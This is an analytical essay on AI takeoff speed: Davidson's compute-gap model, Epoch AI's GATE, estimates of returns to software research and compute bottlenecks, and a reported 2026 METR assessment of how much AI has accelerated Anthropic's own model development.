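Davidson lists several omissions from his model. It has no input for training data or for the simulated environments in which AI can practise tasks. Takeoff will be slower if these take years to build for the hardest tasks, and could be faster if AI can produce them quickly. The model also ignores the delay between developing an AI and using it. Davidson expects this delay to be short in AI research and chip production, which face less regulation and don't depend on the public's trust.

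New paradigms are harder to include because effective compute can't represent them. A discovery that suddenly gave AI many new abilities could let it cross even a wide gap almost at once. Davidson assigns a probability of about 6% to a jump equal to more than ten years of progress around human level.

He adjusted his final estimates by eye to allow for these problems. His median is still 3 years, but his 10th percentile is 0.3 years and his 90th is 20. His probabilities for very fast or very slow takeoffs therefore depend heavily on his judgement about what the simulation leaves out.

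Davidson's model did allow for AI making up for less training by thinking for longer, a possibility that has become more important since 2023. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the AI model 30 times bigger. He thought this could reduce the training needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude or more, and including it in his takeoff model brought its AGI forecast forward by about five years.

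### Checking the milestones

To check directly whether AI had reached the milestones defined in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, testers would need a representative sample of paid tasks, weighted by earnings. They would give firms up to a year to adapt each task to AI, then see whether the AI did it well enough to be profitable. They would also have to work out whether there was enough computing power to replace everyone doing those tasks.

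How much people use AI today is a poor substitute for such a test. AI has been able to write emails for years, but an Epoch AI researcher looked through some they had received and found good reasons why people had still written them. For example, the AI didn't know the researcher's schedule or what the researcher and the sender had discussed before. If a firm could profitably give the AI this information within a year, writing these emails would already count towards Davidson's 20%, even though nobody had automated it.

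If AI were adding about $10 trillion a year to world output, it would probably have passed the 20% milestone. A much smaller figure wouldn't rule that out, because firms might just be slow to adopt AI. The 100% milestone is easier to rule out, because it takes only one important cognitive task that AI still can't do after a serious effort. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that AI matches human experts in some fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, but still struggles with other tasks. The institute concludes that AI can't yet reliably automate most cognitive labour.

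Davidson's best-guess inputs also imply a schedule that we can compare with events. The dates below assume 10.7-fold annual growth from 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020, with no further speed-up from AI.

| Tasks AI can do | Effective compute needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Automation begins | 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP | late 2026 |
| 5% | 10<sup>30.6</sup> FLOP | mid-2027 |
| 20% | 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP | late 2028 |
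| 50% | 10<sup>33.7</sup> FLOP | mid-2030 |
| 100% | 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP | mid-2032 |

The first row already looks too late, since AI agents can do many programming and research tasks that take people hours. That suggests AI needs less compute than Davidson assumed, at least for the easiest tasks. The width of the gap depends on whether the requirement for 100% is also lower. If it is, takeoff could begin sooner and last just as long, but if only the easy tasks need less compute, the gap is wider than 4 OOMs.

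### Does GATE repair the faults?

Epoch AI built a newer model, *GATE* (2025), which keeps Davidson's gap but embeds it in a fuller model of the economy. The share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

share = f + (1 − f) × (log<sub>10</sub>C − log<sub>10</sub>T + Δ)/Δ

Here C is effective compute, T is the amount needed for full automation, Δ is the gap in orders of magnitude (OOMs) and f is the share of tasks automated at the start. The formula applies while AI is crossing the gap. If Δ is 4, each additional OOM of effective compute automates a quarter of the tasks that were not automated at the start.

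This removes the odd effect on easy tasks. If T rises a thousandfold and Δ by 3, automation still begins at the same amount of compute and then proceeds more slowly. GATE also replaces Davidson's sudden wake-up with an imaginary planner who chooses how much to invest each year, and it makes very rapid expansion of the chip supply more expensive. Users can assume either that displaced workers move freely to other tasks or that they never work again.

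GATE also leaves out training data, treats all algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute, and has a fixed list of tasks, so no new kinds of work can appear. An optional setting makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever automate everything, but in the simulation it always does. The planner also invests for the good of society, whereas real AI companies compete and may hold back or rush out their systems. Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, calls some of its assumptions about costs controversial, but says writing them down gives researchers a starting point for argument.

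GATE may be less useful than Davidson's model for studying a takeoff that begins inside AI companies. In GATE, hardware and software progress depends on research spending, so AI speeds up research mainly by making the economy richer. In Davidson's model, AI also does the research itself, which can speed up progress before the wider economy has changed much.

In Epoch AI's GATE model, AI automation raises economic growth from the recent 3% a year to between 6% and 60%, with the gains arriving over roughly a decade. Epoch AI stresses that these results aren't its forecasts. GATE has more than forty parameters, but the gap is the main one that determines how quickly automation proceeds. If GATE and Davidson's model gave similar takeoff times, that would be weak confirmation, because both depend on the gap, which hasn't been measured.

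## When would AI-driven research bend the curve upward?

In Davidson's model, progress speeds up during takeoff because AI takes over a growing share of research tasks. That source of acceleration ends once AI does all of them. Progress could then keep accelerating because better AI does more research, or slow down because each further improvement is harder to find. If it keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

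### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Most models of such an explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology. For AI software, it becomes:

growth rate of S = δ × R<sup>λ</sup> × S<sup>−β</sup>

S is software efficiency, R is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by about 30% unless the research workforce grows.

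When people do the research, R doesn't depend on S. But if AI does it, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers whenever the software becomes twice as efficient. R is then proportional to S, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S<sup>λ − β</sup>

The returns to software research, r, equal λ/β. As software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

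The same equation shows how strong the acceleration is. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ − β</sup>, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>β − λ</sup> times as long as the last. In the simplest case, λ is 1 and β is 1/r, and this multiplier is 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the next nine go as follows:

| r | Each doubling time, relative to the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a thousandfold gain) |
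|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.6 days | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 35 days | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 100 days | 2.7 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4 years | 15 years |

The speed of takeoff depends much less on whether r is slightly above or below 1 than on whether it is 0.7 or 3. In the model, progress accelerates forever at r = 1.05 and gradually slows at r = 0.95, but the thousandfold gain takes 2.4 years in the first case and 3.2 years in the second.

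The pace also changes more gently if extra researchers add less to progress. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) multiply the length of each doubling by 2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup> to get the length of the next, where p is lower if AI researchers duplicate each other's work or share scarce computing power. Under their central assumptions, p is 0.3, so each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last at r = 1.2 and 1.09 times as long at r = 0.7.

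### Why the past curve is straight either way

While people do the research, r can be estimated because it is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people do.

Suppose the research workforce grows by a constant percentage each year. Software then settles into steady exponential growth, at the rate where the gain from extra researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

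growth rate of software = r × growth rate of research input

This is a straight line on a logarithmic chart for any positive value of r. With software efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, r is 1.2 if research input grew about 2.1-fold a year, and 0.7 if it grew 3.7-fold. The software curve looks the same in both cases, but if AI took over the research and the stock of chips stopped growing, it would bend upward in the first case and flatten in the second.

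This largely explains why smooth past progress can't settle the argument about takeoff. The line was straight because AI companies kept hiring, not because the technology has a natural growth rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that with fixed inputs, growth would stay exponential only if r were exactly 1. Forecasting which way the curve will bend therefore requires measuring research effort as well as software progress.

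### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, directly compares the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. Efficiency doubling times range from 25 days for an AI that plays the video game Dota to 16 months for training image-recognition models. Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models and estimate that the models' efficiency doubles about every six months. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies an r above 1.

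*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort by the number of published papers. It fits Jones's equation to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and gets central estimates above 1 in all three.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's 2024 paper *Estimating Idea Production* got a lower figure for computer chess. Tadepalli collects most of these estimates:

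| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency doubling times in several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

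The figure of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8, because a more efficient training method can also produce a more capable model, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training stage. They then lower it to 3, because the supply of computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7, because researchers could no longer make the easy gains that appear each time hardware reaches a new scale. Finally, they subtract 0.5 because returns will probably worsen as software approaches its limits.

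These adjustments first nearly triple r, then cut it by more than two thirds. The result is close to the original 1.4 only because the guesses happen to cancel out. Davidson and Houlden therefore give r a wide range, with about a 60% chance that it is above 1.

The estimates without such adjustments have problems too. Ho and Whitfill point out that the number of papers on language models is a poor measure of the research behind them. Residual connections, for example, are a standard part of today's language models but came from computer vision. Their other measure, staff and computing power at OpenAI, leaves out academic research that OpenAI builds on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume it was constant.

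Whether the estimate of r crosses the threshold can depend on what counts as an input. From late 2022 to 2025, in natural log terms, OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 a year, its spending on compute by 1.3, and software efficiency by about 1.1. If staff is the only input, r is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. If compute makes up two thirds of the input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate from its share of spending, r is about 0.96.

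### Full automation can speed up progress even if r is below 1

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates after AI takes over the research, but the takeover itself can cause a large one-off jump in speed. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, but progress speeds up by much less because the AIs duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. A simple version of their model gives a speed-up of about 15-fold, the product of a factor of 2.8 from the extra copies and 5.5 from the faster thinking. Faster thinking helps more than extra copies because it doesn't add anyone to coordinate with.

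Davidson and Houlden also draw on surveys. Five AI researchers expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. If software has been responsible for half of AI progress, it would have to speed up about tenfold to produce a fivefold overall speed-up. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They keep their estimate fairly low partly because weaker AI may have found the easy improvements by then.

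An eightfold speed-up would matter even if it didn't last. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has been doubling every three months, counting gains in capability as well as efficiency. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes two and a half years. With the speed-up, the first doubling takes 11 days. If r is only 0.7 and p is 0.3, each doubling takes 9% longer than the last, but the thousandfold gain still takes only about six months. The explosion has technically fizzled, but software has still progressed five times as much as it would have in that time at the old rate.

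An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a long acceleration, because software has limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by another 6 to 16 OOMs after full automation, and they assume that r falls steadily to zero over that range. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way through, after 1 to 3 OOMs. Progress then slows, though it may still be much faster than under human researchers.

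Their simulations give about a 60% chance that software alone will compress at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace into one year, and about a 20% chance that it will compress at least ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It also assumes full automation from the start, whereas AI would probably take over research gradually, so some of the speed-up would come earlier.

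### Could a shortage of compute stop the explosion?

A fixed stock of chips also limits how many experiments AI researchers can run. Ho and Whitfill argue that this limit could stop an explosion at any value of r, if progress requires both labour and experiments.

A milder version of the problem gives each input a fixed weight:

research input = labour<sup>1/3</sup> × compute<sup>2/3</sup>

The weights come from Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. If labour increases 900-fold and compute stays the same, research input rises only about tenfold. The feedback also weakens, because r has to be multiplied by labour's weight of about one third. Dividing Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r by three puts them all below 1, with the estimate for language models falling from 1.89 to 0.63.

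This formula still assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in this formula. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can keep raising research output on its own. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research output, however many researchers there are. At zero, labour and compute work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

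Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this elasticity in two ways. Counting all research compute as the input gave an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which leaves room for an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips. Counting experiments at the scale of the largest models gave −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which is effectively zero and comes close to ruling out such an explosion.

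The answers differ because the largest models keep growing. Suppose a company's research compute and the compute it needs to train a leading model both rise a hundredfold. The company has a hundred times as many FLOP for research, but it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. The same history can therefore be read as evidence that companies easily substitute cheap computing for researchers, or that the number of important experiments they run hardly responds to the cost of those experiments.

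The better measure depends on whether discoveries made with small models also work in large ones. If they do, AI researchers could test most ideas with little compute. But tests on small models would have missed the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting, which began to beat ordinary prompting only in fairly large models. Nobody knows how common such cases are.

Davidson and Houlden reply that software has kept improving in recent years even though the number of experiments at the largest scale hasn't grown. They also think that improvements made after the main training stage need much less compute to test. For these reasons, they lower r only from 4 to 3 to account for the bottleneck, rather than dividing it by three. Their reply shows that progress doesn't require a growing number of large experiments. But the workforce grew by a few times in that period, not 900-fold, so we can infer little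 about what would happen if hundreds of times as many researchers shared the same experiments.

Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This holds for experiments on models of a given ability. Better algorithms help less if the useful experiments are always on the best model the chips can train, because those experiments would keep using all the available compute.

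Researchers' guesses suggest that compute is a weaker bottleneck. In interviews for *AI 2027*, which Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers thought their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. In the weighted formula, this implies a weight of about 0.22 for compute instead of two thirds, so r would fall by less than a quarter. But the researchers were imagining their own work with smaller compute budgets, a much smaller change than full automation would bring.

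Ho and Whitfill think direct experiments would help more than further analysis of the existing data. A company could randomly give researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also test whether methods developed on small models still work on large ones. The second experiment can be very expensive, because checking a method at the largest scale requires enough compute to train a leading model.

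### Would thousands of AI researchers be useful?

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that one researcher can get a lot out of three or four AI agents, but few people could find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone could for 300. He expects AI systems that manage other agents to have the same difficulty. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar ideas, so each additional copy contributes less.

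In Jones's equation, this means λ is lower for AI researchers than for people, which would lower r. The published estimates don't capture this effect because they are based on human researchers, who differ from one another in training and interests. But a company can run its AI researchers faster instead of adding more of them, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

Lambert also thinks AI can automate only a narrow part of research. An agent can lower a model's test loss, but the best researchers combine many methods and balance many goals at once. He predicts that AI will become central to AI development without causing a fast takeoff, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. He bases this on experience rather than measurements. His argument is most convincing for the period before full automation, while people still choose the research directions and allocate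 the chips.

### Capability and efficiency both have to improve

The simple model treats a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. He finds that an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and that extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

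As in Davidson's model, the tasks that only people can do limit how much efficiency alone can increase research output. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, if AI can do 90% of research tasks, output can reach at most about 370 times what people could produce without AI.

Greater capability is also not enough on its own, because the AI workforce grows through better efficiency. If AI learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more work. If that workforce is equivalent to the human one, total research labour only doubles, even if AI can do every task.

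Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. All the growth rates below are yearly changes in the natural logarithm. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate by the growth rate of research staff:

efficiency returns = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07

To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have grown at a rate of 1.93 a year since 2023. He counts only the 46% of that growth due to better algorithms, because training compute would stop growing if the chips were fixed. He then estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. As the share of work that only people can do shrinks, the ceiling on research rises. He finds that the ceiling rises 3.45 times as fast as research input has grown, so the capability returns are 3.45.

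Both conditions hold at these central values, but the efficiency condition only barely holds. If efficiency progress were about 6% slower, the ratio would fall to 1.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in published research. The result depended mostly on efficiency:

| Conditions that hold | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
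| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the input ranges to cover the available evidence, which is noisy and comes from a period when people did most of the research. The conclusion that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle is firmer, because it depends only on which ratio is lower, and efficiency's is lower in 80% of the simulations.

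The capability figure also has weaknesses. The estimate of how much work each longer horizon automates relies on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli includes tasks of over an hour, the estimate falls by more than half, which would put the capability returns at about 1.4, still above 1. A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real research, so AI may be taking over that research more slowly than the horizons suggest.

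### Why efficiency is the main uncertainty

In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

His central rate combines four estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten:

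| Evidence | Yearly growth rate | Weight | Efficiency returns from this estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cost of running models at a fixed score | 1.17 | One half | 1.4 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 0.99 | One sixth | 1.2 |
| Compute needed to train image-recognition models | 0.92 | One sixth | 1.1 |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | One sixth | 0.1 |

The first estimate is the closest to the input the model requires, because the cost of running AI determines how many AI researchers a company can have. But it covers only openly available models over a short period, and efficiency was inferred from prices after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

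The last estimate comes from retraining old models with and without particular innovations. Improvements that help equally at every scale accounted for only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. A further gain of about 2,700-fold came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, and researchers might not find many more of those with a fixed stock of chips. If only the smaller gain continued, the efficiency condition would clearly fail. Tadepalli gives this result little weight in the central estimate, but it may deserve more attention because it comes closest to separating software progress from growth in compute. Researchers may still find plenty of scale-dependent gains using chips already in use, though, so 0.09 is probably too pessimistic.

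Tadepalli leaves out compute for experiments, so a bottleneck there could prevent an explosion even when both of his conditions hold. His model also never reaches full automation, and it treats an AI with much better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient. Such an AI could make progress faster than his results suggest.

### Each research cycle takes time

If r stays above 1, software efficiency in Jones's equation becomes infinite at a finite date. At r = 1.2, with a first doubling of 100 days, that takes about two and a half years. On a chart, the curve would approach a vertical line. Nobody working on these models expects efficiency to actually become infinite, but whatever prevents that affects how fast progress could become.

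Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equations wrongly treat the feedback as continuous. Research happens in cycles, in which an AI develops an improvement, a company builds it into a new system, and that system starts on the next improvement. He calls the length of a cycle the generation time.

Ord uses a 1985 example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to show what an asymptote requires. In it, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. This requires the doubling time to become arbitrarily short.

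If no cycle can take less than some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles fit before any date. Each one brings a finite improvement, so the total is finite too. Suppose that Solomonoff's cycles can't take less than a month:

| | No minimum | One-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First five doublings | 46.5 months | 46.5 months |
| Sixth doubling | 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Gain by the end of year 4 | Infinite | 64-fold |
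| Growth after that | Undefined | About 4,000-fold a year |

The minimum removes the asymptote, but growth is still extremely fast. The two paths are identical for almost four years, so an observer couldn't tell from the early data which one the world was on.

Growth can stay superexponential with a fixed generation time if each cycle brings a larger proportional improvement than the last. Suppose a capability score is squared every three months. Starting from 2, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within a year. Its doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, but the score is finite on every date. Jones's equation, in its usual continuous form, doesn't allow this. If AI does the research and r is constant, growth is either at most exponential or reaches infinity at a finite date.

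How short the cycles can get depends on what the AI is improving. An agent can rewrite the program that manages its own work in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. Ord expects the fastest cycles to run out of useful improvements unless the slower ones advance too. On the delay from retraining, Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms can also shorten training runs. Shorter runs could reduce the generation time a lot, but Ord doubts they could bring it close to zero.

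He finds it plausible that progress starts at the exponential rate set by human researchers, accelerates as AI shortens the cycles, and settles into a much faster exponential when they can't get any shorter. It would then level off as AI approaches some limit. The superexponential part would only be a transition between two exponentials, and the speed of takeoff would depend on how fast the second one is.

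Ord stresses that AI progress can be dangerous without a vertical asymptote. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year.

His argument also limits what a measured value of r can show. An estimate above 1 is some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but it covers only the range of software that researchers have already explored, and the feedback could weaken or strengthen outside it. An AI's monthly growth rate could rise from 10% to 20% to 30% and keep rising indefinitely without an asymptote, although many economic models would imply that one was coming. Ord therefore suggests that AI companies report their generation times, especially for the main stage of training and for reinforcement learning. If those times stopped falling, that would be an early sign that the acceleration was ending.

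## Has AI's own research work already bent the curve?

Ord's suggestion depends on AI companies publishing data they mostly keep secret. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine a large amount of it. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. If that is right, the feedback loop Good described is already visible in a capability curve.

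### Why a steeper curve can have many causes

A capability curve bends upward when one of its causes starts growing faster, so high spending alone is not enough. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), and only 27% of that went to serving paid use. The rest covered training, research and free users, among other things. If research spending has been growing at the same percentage rate for years, it helps to explain the old straight line but not the bend.

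A company's models could start improving faster because it scales up training compute faster, hires faster, runs more experiments, finds a better training method or has AI do more research. Only the last of these feeds back on itself, because a better model is then also a better researcher. After any of the others, the company has to find the next speed-up itself. For example, the training methods behind reasoning models probably contributed to the one-off speed-up in Epoch AI's index in 2024.

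AI labour can also bend the curve only once. If AI makes a company's researchers twice as productive and later models help no more than that, progress speeds up and then stays at the new rate. We therefore need to know whether AI caused the acceleration and whether its contribution is still growing.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's description of the data, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR receives no payment from AI companies for its work, though they do give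 it access to their models.

METR's full report was about 100 pages long, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too.

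thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. It may do, but METR also says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than METR itself thinks is ideal.

The main published evidence is that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025. METR, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, said Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

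The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. A document published with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

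Mixing released and unreleased models can distort a trend if their dates aren't comparable. Suppose a company releases each model two months after finishing it. If an analyst dates the older models by release and the newest by completion, a year of steady progress appears to take ten months, so growth looks 1.2 times as fast. An error of that size is far too small to explain a figure of 1.9.

METR's overall judgement is broader than the index. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Members of METR's team also disagreed.

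### Could training compute explain it?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The details are not public, but a rough calculation shows why this is one of METR's safer conclusions.

Suppose Anthropic's training compute had been quadrupling every year, as in the earlier example from Whitfill and colleagues. In their model, better algorithms also depend on compute, so algorithmic progress speeds up along with compute growth. To make overall progress 1.9 times as fast, compute would have to grow about 14-fold a year (4<sup>1.9</sup>). If algorithms kept improving at their old rate regardless of compute, it would have to grow about 42-fold a year. Anyone with access to Anthropic's training records would notice a change that large.

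METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in Anthropic's other spending. Extra experiments, new staff or better training data could still have contributed.

The finding also implies that algorithmic progress accelerated more than overall progress did. If training compute accounted for 53% of the old rate of progress and kept growing as before, algorithms, which accounted for the other 47%, must produce the whole increase. For total progress to double, algorithmic progress must become about 3.1 times as fast, since 0.53 + 0.47 × 3.1 is about 2. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because progress depends so much on compute and returns to other inputs diminish.

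### What the 80% guess implies

According to Infobae, METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but considers this number very uncertain. The estimate is a judgement based on all the evidence, including the parts Anthropic removed, rather than the result of a published calculation.

The 80% applies to the increase in speed, not to the research as a whole. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, the increase is 1, and AI is responsible for 0.8 of it. Without that contribution, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2). METR's range gives the following results:

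| Current rate, compared with the old one | Rate without AI's part of the increase | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

The speed-ups are slightly too low if AI was already helping before October 2025, because the old rate then includes some of its work.

This distinction removes some of the apparent conflict between METR and Anthropic. A company's research speed can double over a year with AI accounting for only part of the increase. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as Benzinga (2026) describes it, said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's central figures are consistent with this, since they imply a factor of 1.7 two months later.

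Anthropic and METR still disagreed about how fast AI was advancing in the summer. Anthropic lowered its confidence in its own assessment because its most concrete tests had become too easy for its models. KSL reports that METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Report and thought the public one understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

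The timing complicates the case for AI as the main cause of the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when it began in late 2025, and that AI's share grew later. If Anthropic's rate of progress has been constant since October 2025, those other factors must have faded at about the same pace as AI's contribution grew, which would be quite a coincidence. It seems more likely that the rate has kept rising, and METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have gone up recently. But one year of benchmark scores is too little to show this clearly.

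### How much faster are the researchers?

Anthropic's staff report much larger productivity gains than the company's overall progress would suggest. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's speed.

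METR (2026) had raised similar objections when it reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* tries to make such productivity claims precise. Its test is whether Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but staff who fit four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, into every hour. Its author considers a fourfold gain of that kind very unlikely for Mythos.

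Controlled trials have found much smaller effects, though with older AI. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the study later that year, developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. As AI improves, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, so these trials are becoming less informative.

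Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates the actual gain in a note published by METR (2026), assuming that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that the new code is as good as the old. In the simplest model, the gain is 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 2.8.

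Kwa's argument works even if coding and other work can't easily replace each other. Suppose every project needs fixed amounts of both, and coding takes half of researchers' time. Once coding takes no time, they can finish twice as many projects, which need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code means they have found uses for the extra code. He concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output.

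But the extra work may have little value. A reader of Kwa's post replied that AI lets their team test many more product ideas, but good ideas turn up about as often as before. In that case, eight times the code would produce much less than 2.8 times the progress. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would not be enough to work out how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research, because researchers also need compute for experiments. By METR's central figures, AI has made Anthropic's algorithmic progress about 2.2 times as fast. That would require researchers to be about 10 times as productive if labour has a weight of one third in research, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, but only 2.7 times as productive if the weight is 0.78, as the interviews for *AI 2027* imply. The staff's estimate of 12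 and Kwa's 2.8 could therefore both fit the same company-wide speedup, which is why Anthropic's total progress is better evidence than any of these measures of individual work.

### What the share of automated work measures

Companies also report how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

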